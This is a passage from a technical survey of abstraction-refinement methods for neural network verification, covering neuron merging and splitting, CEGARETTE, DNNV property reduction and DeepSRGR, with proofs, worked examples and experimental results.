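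Elboher and colleagues omit the proof that N̄(x) ≥ N(x), but it is short. Suppose the method merges two inc neurons j and k into t. The previous layer is unchanged, and its values uₚ are at least 0 because they come from ReLUs. The weight from each neuron p in that layer to t is at least as large as the weights from p to j and k, so multiplying by uₚ and summing over p gives t an input at least as large as that of j or k. ReLU is nondecreasing, so t's output aₜ is also at least as large as theirs.

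The outgoing weights of t are the sums of those of j and k, so t sends the next layer what j and k would send if both had the value aₜ. The merged network therefore outputs what the original would output if we raised j and k to aₜ. Both neurons are inc, so raising them cannot lower the output. Merging dec neurons uses the smaller weights, which lowers their value, and this also cannot lower the output. Merging preserves the type of every neuron, so the argument applies again to the next merge.

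The proof requires uₚ ≥ 0, which can fail for the first hidden layer because it receives the network's inputs, and these can be negative. Elboher and colleagues state the result for every input, but it fails for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1]. Both neurons are pos-inc, and merging them gives 2ReLU(x). At x = −1 the merged network outputs 0 while f outputs 1, so the merge is unsound.

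Shifting the input fixes the problem. With x = x′ − 1 and x′ between 0 and 2, the neurons become ReLU(x′ − 1) and ReLU(−x′ + 1), and the merged network is 2ReLU(x′ + 1). This merge is sound, but it gives an upper bound of 6 on the region, whereas plain intervals gave 2. Merging works well only when the neurons have similar incoming weights.

### Splitting a merged neuron

A refinement step splits one group of merged neurons into two. Let N̄ be the network before the step and N̄′ the network after it. If the step undoes the most recent merge, then

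N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x).

The first inequality holds because N̄′ comes from N by merging. The second holds because one more merge turns N̄′ back into N̄. The refined network is therefore sound and no looser than before.

Some splits tighten the result more than others. For example, suppose a network has one input x ≥ 0 and three pos-inc neurons, with incoming weights 10, 8 and 1 and outgoing weights all equal to 1. It computes 10x + 8x + x = 19x. Merging all three neurons gives one with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 3, so the merged network computes 30x.

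| Groups, by incoming weight | Neurons | Output | Maximum for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 8, 1} | 1 | 30x | 30 |
| {10, 1} and {8} | 2 | 2·10x + 8x = 28x | 28 |
| {10} and {8, 1} | 2 | 10x + 2·8x = 26x | 26 |
| {10, 8} and {1} | 2 | 2·10x + x = 21x | 21 |
| {10}, {8} and {1} | 3 | 19x | 19 |

If the property is y ≤ 22 on [0, 1], splitting off the third neuron gives a two-neuron network that is enough to prove it. Either of the other splits also gives a two-neuron network, but the property cannot be proved with it.

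### Letting the counterexample choose

Merging and splitting serve as the abstraction and refinement steps of a CEGAR loop, in which an existing verifier checks each N̄.

To choose the split, Elboher and colleagues compare every original neuron with the merged neuron that now represents it. Each incoming edge gets the score

|original weight − merged weight| × |original value − merged value|,

with both values taken at the spurious counterexample. The method splits off the neuron with the highest-scoring edge. In the example, the full merge might produce the counterexample x = 1, where N̄ outputs 30 and N outputs 19. The merged neuron has weight 10 and value 10, so the three scores are 0, 2 × 2 = 4 and 9 × 9 = 81. The method splits off the third neuron, which is the right choice.

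However, the score ignores outgoing weights, so it can lead to a poor choice of split. Suppose the second neuron's outgoing weight is 20 instead of 1. The original network then computes 171x and the full merge 220x. The scores don't change, so the method again splits off the third neuron, which gives 211x. Splitting off the second would give 180x, and splitting off the first, which has a score of 0, would give 178x.

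The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because all the merging happens at the start and every later step adds a neuron. An ACAS Xu network has at most 1,200 neurons after copying, and merging leaves at least one in each hidden layer, so the loop makes fewer than 1,200 refinements before it returns to the original function, where no counterexample can be spurious. The method is therefore sound and complete if the verifier is.

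### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues used the verifier Marabou and tried two ways of building the first abstract network. "Abstraction to saturation" merges every neuron it can, which leaves at most four per hidden layer. "Indicator-guided" abstraction keeps merging the pair of neurons with the most similar incoming weights until the merged network violates the property on one of a set of sampled inputs. Saturation was almost always faster, probably because very small networks are so quick to verify. They had expected the more careful indicator-guided method to be faster.

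They then compared saturation with plain Marabou on two properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Saturation solved 58 of the 90 queries and plain Marabou solved 35. On queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with saturation and 63,671 seconds with plain Marabou. The final abstract networks had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs), so the speedup did not come from a smaller final network.

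The second test had 900 robustness queries with a radius of 0.1. Plain Marabou solved 893 of them and the merging method solved 805, but the merging method was faster on the queries both solved, with a median time of 0.026 seconds compared with 15.07. The authors expected most of these networks to be robust at such radii. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later found in *CLEVEREST* that almost all the queries had real counterexamples, so the short times measure how quickly the method finds violations more than how quickly it proves robustness.

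### The order of undoing merges

Elboher and colleagues define the refined network only by its new grouping of neurons, without regard to the order of the merges. The order makes no difference within one group, but Liu, Xing and colleagues showed in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) that changing the order of merges in adjacent layers can produce a different network.

A small network illustrates the problem. For x ≥ 0, let v₁ = v₂ = ReLU(x), v₃ = ReLU(2v₁ + v₂), v₄ = ReLU(v₁ + 3v₂) and y = v₃ + v₄. The original output is 3x + 4x = 7x.

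- If we merge v₁ and v₂ first, the new neuron has weight 3 to v₃ and weight 4 to v₄. Merging v₃ and v₄ then keeps the larger weight, 4, and the output is 8x.
- If we merge v₃ and v₄ first, the new neuron has weight 2 from v₁ and weight 3 from v₂. Merging v₁ and v₂ then adds these weights to make 5, and the output is 10x.

Suppose the verifier has the first of these networks, with output 8x, and separates v₁ and v₂ while leaving v₃ and v₄ merged. The new network outputs 2(2x + 3x) = 10x, so it is looser despite having more neurons, though it is still sound. The proof of the second inequality fails because merging v₁ and v₂ again would give 10x, not the 8x that the verifier started from.

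Liu and colleagues prevent this with a dependency graph. A merge depends on the merges that created the neurons it combines, and on earlier merges in the layers directly before and after. The verifier may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. They prove that every such refinement satisfies N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x). In the example, the verifier must separate v₃ and v₄ first, which reduces 8x to 7x.

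Their condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the verifier merged v₃ and v₄ first and reached 10x, the graph lets it separate only v₁ and v₂, which leaves the output at 10x. Separating v₃ and v₄ would have given 7x immediately.

Another solution is to rebuild the network after every refinement and always merge the later layers first. For inc neurons, the weight from group A to group B is then

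Σ over a in A of the largest weight from a to any neuron in B.

Splitting B takes each maximum over fewer neurons, so no weight into B can grow. Splitting A divides the sum between two neurons, neither of which has a larger value than the merged neuron had. Dec neurons work the same way with the inequalities reversed. Splitting any group next therefore cannot loosen the result, but the starting network may be coarser, as with 10x instead of 8x.

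### Freezing neurons

Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of initial copies. They dropped the distinction between pos and neg, because the merge proof uses only the inc and dec types. An inc copy keeps the positive edges to inc neurons and the negative edges to dec neurons, and a dec copy keeps the rest. The neuron with weights 2, −1 and 4 then needs two copies instead of three, and the network at most doubles in size.

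Their second change is to "freeze" neurons, which means replacing an inc neuron with its upper bound on the region, or a dec neuron with its lower bound. This constant moves into the biases of the next layer, so the neuron disappears. Like merging, freezing is sound because it only raises the values of inc neurons and lowers those of dec neurons.

In the example with weights 10, 8 and 1 on [0, 1], freezing the third neuron gives 18x + 1, which has the true maximum of 19. The best merged network with two neurons reaches 21. Freezing all three neurons gives a constant 19, which is the plain interval bound. That bound is exact here only because all three neurons are largest at the same input.

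The NARv tool picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value and then chooses the merge or freeze that seems to lose the least accuracy. It computes the bounds for freezing only once, on the original network. After a spurious counterexample, it undoes the permitted step with the largest difference in values at that input. It repeats this until the counterexample is gone, and only then calls the verifier again.

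The experiments ran NARv with Marabou on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 classifier with six hidden layers of 100. Each radius had 25 robustness queries for the first network and 12 for the second, and each query had a ten-hour limit. The mean times include queries that timed out.

| Network | Radius | Solved, NARv | Solved, Marabou | Mean time, NARv (s) | Mean time, Marabou (s) |
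|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 60 |
| Digits | 0.03 | 25 | 22 | 972 | 7,085 |
| Digits | 0.04 | 25 | 15 | 2,458 | 17,063 |
| Digits | 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 8,057 | 28,465 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 1,582 | 8,824 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 8 | 4 | 12,545 | 28,516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 7 | 0 | 15,242 | 36,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 7 | 0 | 15,201 | 36,000 |

Abstraction helped most on the hard queries and slowed down the easiest ones. When used with another verifier, Planet, NARv took 54% to 78% less time on the digit queries, all of which Planet could already solve. On CIFAR-10, it raised the number of queries solved from 1 to 21 out of 48.

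More recent work merges neurons with similar bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method in the verifier CORA that does this and adds intervals to the biases to cover the difference from the original network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses this kind of merging to explain a network's decisions, and notes that a refined network is guaranteed to lie inside the old one only if it merges no neurons that the old one kept separate.

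### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. If we disconnect one neuron from its patch, many earlier neurons may no longer affect the output. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses this effect in a tool called CNN-Abs.

CNN-Abs chooses a layer and computes lower and upper bounds for its neurons. It then cuts their incoming edges, treats each neuron as a free input within its bounds, and deletes every hidden neuron that no longer reaches the output. Unlike freezing, this keeps the whole interval, so it doesn't need inc and dec copies. Cutting edges can loosen the result because it removes the dependencies between neurons. For example, if two neurons copy an input x in [−1, 1] and the output is their difference, the true output is always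 0. Cutting the second neuron's incoming edge lets it vary freely in [−1, 1], so the output can reach 2.

This is sound because, for any real input, the value each cut neuron has in the original network lies within its bounds. With the cut neurons set to those values, the abstract network reproduces the original output. Refinement reconnects some of the neurons. Because all the cut neurons are in one layer, a reconnected neuron depends only on the real input, and its value also lies within the old bounds. The previous abstraction therefore allowed every output that the refined one allows.

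The method needs good bounds through max-pooling layers, which output the largest value b in a group a₁, …, aₖ. For any number λ, b ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(aᵢ − λ). If λ is at least as large as every lower bound lᵢ, we can replace each ReLU with its chord:

b ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(uᵢ − λ)(aᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

CNN-Abs uses this constraint with two values of λ, and another constraint based on the two largest upper bounds. In a small example by Ostrovsky and colleagues, the new constraints lower a bound from 7 to 6.5.

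CNN-Abs and plain Marabou were compared on three digit classifiers of 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, with 100 images and three radii for each. CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many of the 900 queries as Marabou. On the queries that both solved, it reduced the average time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. The order in which neurons were reconnected made little difference. The most successful rule ranked neurons by their average value on test images with the same label and did not use the spurious counterexample.

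### The cost of repeated refinement

Each refinement requires another call to the verifier, and together these calls can take more computation than verifying the original network directly. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, acknowledge that this can happen when the rules for merging and splitting are poor.

The total time depends on how quickly verification time grows with the size of the network. If each extra neuron doubles the verification time, all the rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one. But if each neuron adds only 1%, refining one neuron at a time for 300 rounds takes about 96 times as long as the last round.

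Initial copying makes the problem worse, because a refined network can become larger than the original. Liu and colleagues measured this on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons, using 900 robustness queries at each radius and a one-hour limit. The table compares NARv with the two forms of the 2019 method. Sizes are the average number of hidden neurons in the abstract networks on which each tool solved its queries.

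| Radius | Solved, NARv | Solved, indicator-guided | Solved, saturation | Size, NARv | Size, indicator-guided | Size, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The 2019 method ended with networks two to three times the size of the originals. NARv's final networks were 10% to 30% smaller than the originals. This supports doubling the network instead of quadrupling it, though NARv also differs from the 2019 method in its freezing and selection rules. Saturation solved fewer queries than indicator-guided abstraction at every radius, the opposite of what the 2019 experiments suggested.

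Ostrovsky and colleagues found that CNN-Abs usually proved robust images safe on small networks after few refinements, but often had to restore the full network when a real counterexample existed. They concluded that gradual refinement is ineffective. The initial abstraction probably contributes to this because it cuts a whole layer, so nothing connects the image to the output, and a counterexample in the abstract network gives no information about which pixels to change.

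### Reusing the earlier search

Verification takes longer partly because each search starts from scratch. Residual reasoning, a method by Elboher, Cohen and Katz, records the branches that the verifier has already ruled out in a coarser network.

Suppose the verifier proves that the abstract network N̄ has no violation in which the merged inc neuron v is active, and a refinement then splits v into v₁ and v₂. The method records "v₁ and v₂ both active" as a conflict for the refined network, so once v₁ is active, the verifier can set v₂ to inactive.

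To prove this, suppose an input x violates the property in the refined network with v₁ active. The old network's output on x is at least as large, so x violates the property there too. The input to v is at least as large as the input to v₁, so v is also active, which contradicts the earlier result. This argument never uses v₂, so it shows that v₁ and v₂ must both be inactive in any violation, which is stronger than the conflict the method records.

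A branch usually fixes the phases of other neurons too, and these have to carry over to the new network. The method therefore requires the same splits in the earlier layers and in the same layer. In later layers, it requires every inc neuron to be active and every dec neuron to be inactive. Returning from the refined network to the coarser one can only raise the values of inc neurons and lower those of dec neurons, so these phases stay the same. The method also has to undo merges in reverse order and needs changes inside the verifier, whereas the 2019 loop can use any verifier unchanged.

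On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit each, this method timed out 102 times and the 2019 version 125 times. The new method was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, with differences of up to five seconds counted as ties. The average number of search states was already small and fell from 7.2 to 5.6, so there was little repeated search to save. The extra bookkeeping took 82 of an average 885 seconds.

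### Testing before verifying

Counterexamples tend to be common in a coarse network, and finding them with a verifier takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore attack each abstract network first, using gradients to search for an input that raises the output above c. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, their tool refines the network and attacks again. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails, so proofs still come from the verifier and remain sound.

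They tested this on the same 90 ACAS Xu queries as the 2019 paper, with a limit of three hours. The 2019 method with saturation solved 41. Adding attacks to the loop raised this to 61, and then also using them to decide when to stop the initial merging raised it to 62. The average number of verifier calls per query fell from 2.24 to 1.09 and then to 1.00. One call is the minimum, because all 90 properties hold and only the verifier can prove them.

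The attacks also showed that, on 28 queries, the 2019 tool had wrongly reported UNSAT for an abstract network that had a counterexample. Some of the developers of that tool and of Marabou confirmed the problem and traced it to networks with both very small and very large weights. Merging can create such networks because it adds up outgoing weights. All 90 properties hold for the original networks, so the final answers happened to be correct despite the invalid proofs.

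## From 2021: splitting and tightening the property itself

The merging methods change only the network, but a verifier can also change the property. If the property combines several conditions with "and" and "or", the verifier can split it into simpler properties and check them one at a time. After merging neurons, it can sometimes raise the threshold for a violation to offset part of what the merge added to the output.

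### Splitting a property into alternatives

Many verifiers accept only certain forms of property. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, present a tool that translates a wide range of properties into forms that 13 existing verifiers can handle. The properties say that if an input satisfies one condition, the network's output satisfies another. Both conditions consist of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The translation has three steps:

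1. Negate the property, which gives a description of its violations.
2. Write the negation in disjunctive normal form. This is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of inequalities joined by "and".
3. Check each alternative separately. If none of them can occur, the property holds.

The number of alternatives in a property's negation depends on the property. For an ACAS Xu network with five advisories, robustness gives four alternatives with one output inequality each, because any of the other four advisories could score higher than the correct one. A property saying that a particular advisory never has the highest score gives one alternative with four inequalities. In the worst case the number grows exponentially. The negation of "(A₁ and B₁) or … or (Aₙ and Bₙ)" has 2ⁿ alternatives, because a violation must make Aᵢ or Bᵢ false for every i.

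### The reduction theorem

An alternative may still contain several output inequalities a₁·y ≤ b₁, …, aₘ·y ≤ bₘ. DNNV turns them into a single comparison by adding a small network after the original outputs y. This network has one hidden neuron ReLU(aⱼ·y − bⱼ) per inequality and two outputs, the sum S of these neurons and a constant 0. The reduced property requires S > 0 for every input that satisfies the alternative's input conditions.

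The theorem of Shriver and colleagues states that the original property holds exactly when all the reduced properties hold.

To prove it, take any input x and any alternative. Each added neuron outputs 0 if its inequality holds and a positive number if it doesn't, so S ≤ 0 exactly when all the output inequalities hold. So x violates the reduced property exactly when it satisfies the whole alternative. The negated property holds exactly when at least one alternative does, so x violates the original property exactly when it violates at least one reduced property. Therefore the original property has no violation exactly when none of the reduced properties has one.

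In an example from the paper, a network classifies pictures of clothes, and whenever it chooses "coat", the score for "pullover" must be at least the score for "sneaker". With only these three classes, the negation is a single alternative: coat ≥ pullover, coat ≥ sneaker and pullover < sneaker. The added network computes

S = ReLU(pullover − coat) + ReLU(sneaker − coat) + ReLU(pullover − sneaker).

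Scores of 5 for coat, 1 for pullover and 3 for sneaker give S = 0, a violation. Swapping the last two scores gives S = 2, which is allowed.

The strict inequality needs extra care because S is also 0 when pullover and sneaker tie. DNNV replaces "pullover − sneaker < 0" with "pullover − sneaker ≤ b′", where b′ is the largest number below 0 that the computer can represent, about −1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. The reals have no largest number below 0, as Shriver and colleagues acknowledge, so a verifier that treats scores as real numbers could miss a violation with a margin smaller than |b′|. Replacing "< 0" with "≤ 0" is always sound, but it counts ties as violations. The problem doesn't arise if the property's output inequalities are strict, as in "the right class scores higher than every other", because their negations are non-strict.

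Elboher and colleagues combine inequalities joined by "or" by adding neurons to a network's outputs, so a single query can cover several alternatives.

Shriver and colleagues checked which verifiers could run on each of 19 existing benchmarks. Of the 223 verifier-benchmark pairs that were possible in principle, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. Some of this increase comes from converting file formats and simplifying networks, not from the reduction.

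### How a current verifier handles "and" and "or"

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a closely related method in α,β-CROWN. The verifier writes the property itself as conditions joined by "and", each a list of inequalities joined by "or". Each condition is the negation of one alternative in DNNV's list. The verifier adds all the conditions to its list of undecided problems and proves each one separately by branch and bound.

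For a condition "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0", it computes lower bounds on F₁ and F₂ together. A piece of the input region is verified once either bound is positive. This is sound but can require splits even for a simple condition. Suppose x is in [−1, 1], F₁ = x + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − x. At least one of them is always positive, but both have a minimum of −0.9, so neither bound proves the condition on the whole region. Splitting at 0 proves it, because F₁ is at least 0.1 on the right half and F₂ is at least 0.1 on the left.

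DNNV's sum needs no split here if the verifier uses linear bounds. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so S ≥ (x + 0.1) + (0.1 − x) = 0.2. The terms in x cancel, which can't happen when the verifier checks each bound separately.

### Making the alternatives disjoint

Suppose a network has three classes and class 1 should always score highest. The negation of this property has two alternatives, y₂ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₁, which overlap when both other classes score at least as high as class 1. We can remove the overlap by changing the second to "y₂ < y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₁".

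| Scores (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Original alternatives that apply | Disjoint alternatives that apply |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | none | none |
| (2, 3, 1) | first | first |
| (2, 1, 3) | second | second |
| (1, 2, 3) | both | first |

The new pair covers the same violations. Any violation with y₂ ≥ y₁ belongs to the first alternative. Any other violation has y₂ < y₁, so it must have y₃ ≥ y₁ and belongs to the second. With more classes, each class's alternative requires that class to score at least as high as the correct class, and every earlier class on the list to score lower than the correct class.

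*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction in the tool DeepSRGR. No violation then appears in more than one alternative, but this alone saves little when the question is only whether a violation exists, because the verifier can stop at the first one. The extra constraint y₂ < y₁ is more useful because it can rule out spurious counterexamples.

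For example, let x range over [−1, 1] and suppose

y₁ = 0.6, y₃ = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) and y₂ = y₃ + 0.05.

Here y₃ is the two-neuron function from the section on neuron splitting, with a maximum of 0.5 and a triangle bound of 0.75. Class 1 therefore always has the largest output, but the verifier cannot use the relaxation to rule out either of the other classes until it splits the first neuron. With overlapping alternatives, the verifier solves three linear programs for each alternative, one for the whole region and one for each of the two branches, making six in total. With disjoint alternatives, the first still takes three, but the second takes only one because y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₂ < y₁ contradict y₂ = y₃ + 0.05, so the total is four.

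The constraint helped because it reused a fact, y₂ < y₁, that the verifier could not prove from the original relaxation without a split. If the original relaxation had proved it, all the relaxation's points would already have satisfied the constraint, and adding it would have changed nothing.

The order also matters. If the verifier starts with class 3, the remaining alternative is "y₂ ≥ y₁ and y₃ < y₁". The relaxation still contains points with y₃ between 0.55 and 0.6, which satisfy both inequalities, so the verifier has to split again and saves no work. Yang and colleagues start with the alternative that seems to have the smallest spurious region, because it should be the easiest to rule out. In this example, however, that rule would choose class 3.

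### The cost of disjoint alternatives

Each later alternative contains more inequalities. For robustness with ten classes, the nine alternatives have 45 output inequalities in total instead of nine.

Making the alternatives disjoint can also increase their number if an earlier one contains "and". For example, "(A and B) or C" becomes three pieces: "A and B", "not A and C", and "A and not B and C". With k alternatives of two inequalities each, there can be up to 2ᵏ − 1 pieces.

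Disjoint pieces also require strict inequalities, which linear programs don't support. Yang and colleagues use y₂ ≤ y₁ instead of y₂ < y₁, so neighboring pieces share the points where the two scores are equal. As with input pieces that share a boundary, the overlap doesn't affect the answer to a yes-or-no question but can affect sums over the pieces.

The verifier also uses these ties to narrow the search. If the network classifies the center of the region correctly but the region contains a violation, another class must tie with the right class for the highest score somewhere on the line between the center and the violation, because the scores change continuously along it. The verifier can therefore replace y₃ ≥ y₁ with y₃ = y₁ and still detect whether a violation exists.

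### How output constraints tighten the bounds

A verifier can also use the violation condition itself to tighten bounds inside the network. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the outputs

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property is y₂ > y₁. The second neuron is always active, and the chord for the first gives y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Together they give

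y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5,

which can be as low as −0.5, so the property remains unproved. But a violation requires y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, and therefore x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. This restricts x₁ to [−1, 0] and x₂ to [−1, −2/3], and narrows the input of the first neuron from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. With the new chord, the lower bound on y₂ − y₁ rises to 0.25, which rules out a violation.

The new bounds hold only for inputs that satisfy the violation condition, but the verifier doesn't need to examine any others. Each extra inequality in a disjoint alternative can tighten the bounds in the same way.

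DeepSRGR repeats this process with linear programs. In tests on four networks that classify digits, with 50 images each, it proved 127 of the 200 images robust, compared with 72 for DeepPoly, the bound propagation method it starts from. The average time per image ranged from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) avoids the linear programs by using multipliers, much as β-CROWN does for its split constraints. If z is a hidden neuron's input and every violation satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, then for every γ ≥ 0, the minimum of z + γh over the region is a lower bound on z at any violation. Because h depends on later layers, tightening one layer's bounds can also help tighten those of earlier layers. The method therefore makes several passes.

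On the same four classifiers, adding these output constraints to α,β-CROWN raised the number of images proved robust from 149 to 154. The gain was larger for an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 properties that α,β-CROWN could not prove immediately, it proved 48 without the constraints and 54 with them. Kotha and colleagues note that this benchmark suits the method because a violation there must satisfy several output conditions at once. Neither set of experiments measures how much disjoint alternatives contribute on their own.

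### Raising the threshold after a merge

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) introduced CEGARETTE, which changes the property together with the network. It builds the merged network N̄ as in the 2019 method, so N̄(x) ≥ N(x), and then raises the violation threshold.

Their example has one input x in [20, 21] and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. The network computes N(x) = 30x + 4x = 34x, and an output above 800 is a violation. Merging the neurons keeps the larger incoming weight and adds the outgoing weights, so the merged network computes N̄(x) = 7 · 10x = 70x.

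| Network | Output range | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 34x | [680, 714] | 800 | property holds |
| Merged, 70x | [1400, 1470] | 800 | spurious counterexample |
| Merged, 70x | [1400, 1470] | 1486 | property holds |

With the old threshold of 800, every input is a spurious counterexample, and the only possible refinement restores the original network N. But the merged network N̄ never outputs less than 1400 and N never outputs more than 714, so merging adds at least 686 to the output. CEGARETTE raises the threshold by this amount, to 1486. N̄ outputs at most 1470, which is below the new threshold, so the property is proved without refinement.

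In general, let l be a lower bound on N̄ over the region, u an upper bound on N, and c the original threshold. CEGARETTE sets

d = max(0, l − u)

and looks for an input with N̄(x) > c + d.

To prove this sound, suppose some input x violates the original property, so N(x) > c. If d = 0, then N̄(x) ≥ N(x) > c. If d > 0, then N̄(x) ≥ l = u + d ≥ N(x) + d > c + d. Either way, x is also a counterexample to the new query, so if the new query has no counterexample, neither does the original.

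However, any property that can be proved with the raised threshold already follows from the bound u. When d > 0, the new threshold is c + l − u. If u > c, this is below l, so N̄ exceeds it at every input and the verifier is certain to find a counterexample. A proof is therefore possible only if u ≤ c, and in that case u alone shows that N never exceeds c. In the example, the bound of 714 proves the property before the verifier is run on the merged network.

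Bounding the difference N̄(x) − N(x) directly would avoid this limitation. In the example, the difference is 36x, which is at least 720, so the threshold could rise to 1520. For larger networks, the verifier would have to analyze N̄ and N together.

### Refinement between whole queries

Since CEGARETTE changes both the network and the property, Cohen and colleagues define abstraction and refinement for whole queries. A query ⟨N̄, P, Q̄⟩ over-approximates ⟨N, P, Q⟩ if UNSAT for the first implies UNSAT for the second. A new query refines an abstract query if it satisfies two conditions:

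- The new query over-approximates the original one.
- The old abstract query over-approximates the new one.

The first condition is soundness. The second means that the new query is no looser, because it can prove the property whenever the old one could.

After a spurious counterexample, CEGARETTE splits a merged neuron and recomputes d for the new network. Cohen and colleagues prove that this satisfies the first condition but not the second, which can fail. For example, suppose three hidden neurons output 10, 5 − 5x and 10 − 5x for x in [0, 1], their sum is N(x) = 25 − 10x, and the threshold is 26.

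- Merging all three neurons gives a constant 30. Since l = 30 and u = 25, the threshold rises by 5 to 31, which proves the property.
- Separating the first neuron from the other two gives 10 + 2(10 − 5x) = 30 − 10x. Now l is 20, so d = 0 and the threshold returns to 26. At x = 0 the output is 30, a spurious counterexample.

The refined network is never above the fully merged one, but its query is looser. The refined network exceeds N by 5 at every input, but CEGARETTE does not detect this because it compares the lowest output of one network, at x = 1, with the highest output of the other, at x = 0. The looser query can't affect the loop's final answer, because the loop stops as soon as it proves the property and would never refine the first of these queries. The loop still terminates, because enough splits restore the original network and threshold.

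### Experiments with CEGARETTE

Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE with the 2019 merging method, using Marabou as the verifier for both. The time limit per query was two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for the three digit classifiers. The last two columns count the queries on which each method needed fewer refinements, among those that both methods finished.

| Networks | Finished, 2019 method | Finished, CEGARETTE | Fewer refinements, 2019 method | Fewer refinements, CEGARETTE |
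|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 73 | 2 |
| Digits, 144 hidden neurons | 396 | 576 | 1 | 283 |
| Digits, 320 hidden neurons | 230 | 718 | 0 | 133 |
| Digits, 224 hidden neurons | 595 | 529 | 6 | 51 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 | 80 | 469 |

CEGARETTE finished 65% more queries overall, but fewer on the third digit classifier, which has 15 hidden layers. Of the queries that both methods finished, it was faster on 764 and slower on 677.

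Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the changed property, because the two tools use the same verifier and the same merging and splitting rules. But CEGARETTE also computes bounds on the original network, and these may explain much of the gain. On ACAS Xu, it finished 851 queries with symbolic intervals and 833 with DeepPoly, but only 397 with plain intervals, the same number as the 2019 method. We would expect this pattern if the better bounds on the original network were already enough to prove many of the properties. Running the same bound propagation on the original networks without merging would test this explanation, but the paper compares CEGARETTE only with the 2019 method.

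## From 2022: when a finer abstraction gives a looser bound

Splitting never loosens plain interval bounds or the optimum of the linear program. Many fast verifiers instead pass linear bounds through the network, choosing the lower line for each unstable neuron by a rule based on the neuron's range. A split changes the range, so it can also change the line, and the new line may fit the rest of the network less well. The bounds remain sound, but they can become looser.

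### A cut that loses precision

One example is the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 1.4]. It equals −x for negative x and 0 elsewhere, so its true minimum is 0. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1, because x + 1 is never negative on this interval. The verifier computes a lower bound on g, so a looser bound is a smaller number.

CROWN's lower line αx can have any slope α from 0 to 1, but a common rule uses only 0 or 1. When x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the rule picks the line x if u ≥ |l| and the line 0 otherwise. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) adopts this rule from earlier verifiers.

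On the whole region, u = 1.4 and |l| = 1, so the rule picks x and gives g ≥ x − x = 0, which is exact. If we halve the region at 0.2, the neuron is active on [0.2, 1.4] and g is exactly 0 there. On [−1, 0.2], the upper end is 0.2, so the rule switches to 0 and gives g ≥ −x, which can be as low as −0.2. After the split, the bound for the whole region is the smaller of the two, −0.2.

The line x is still valid on [−1, 0.2] and would still give 0 there. The whole loss comes from the switch.

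The rule minimizes the area between the chord and the lower line. That area is ½(u − l)u with the line 0 and ½(u − l)|l| with the line x. On [−1, 0.2] these areas are 0.12 and 0.6, so 0 is the better choice for the neuron by itself. But the output also contains the term −x, which only the line x cancels.

The size of the loss depends on where the cut falls:

| Cut at | Bound on left piece | Bound on right piece | Overall bound |
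|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Further splits eventually restore the bound that the verifier had with a single piece. Halving [−1, 0.2] at −0.4 leaves the bound at −0.2, and then halving [−0.4, 0.2] at −0.1 brings it back to 0, with four pieces in total.

### Symbolic intervals with fresh variables

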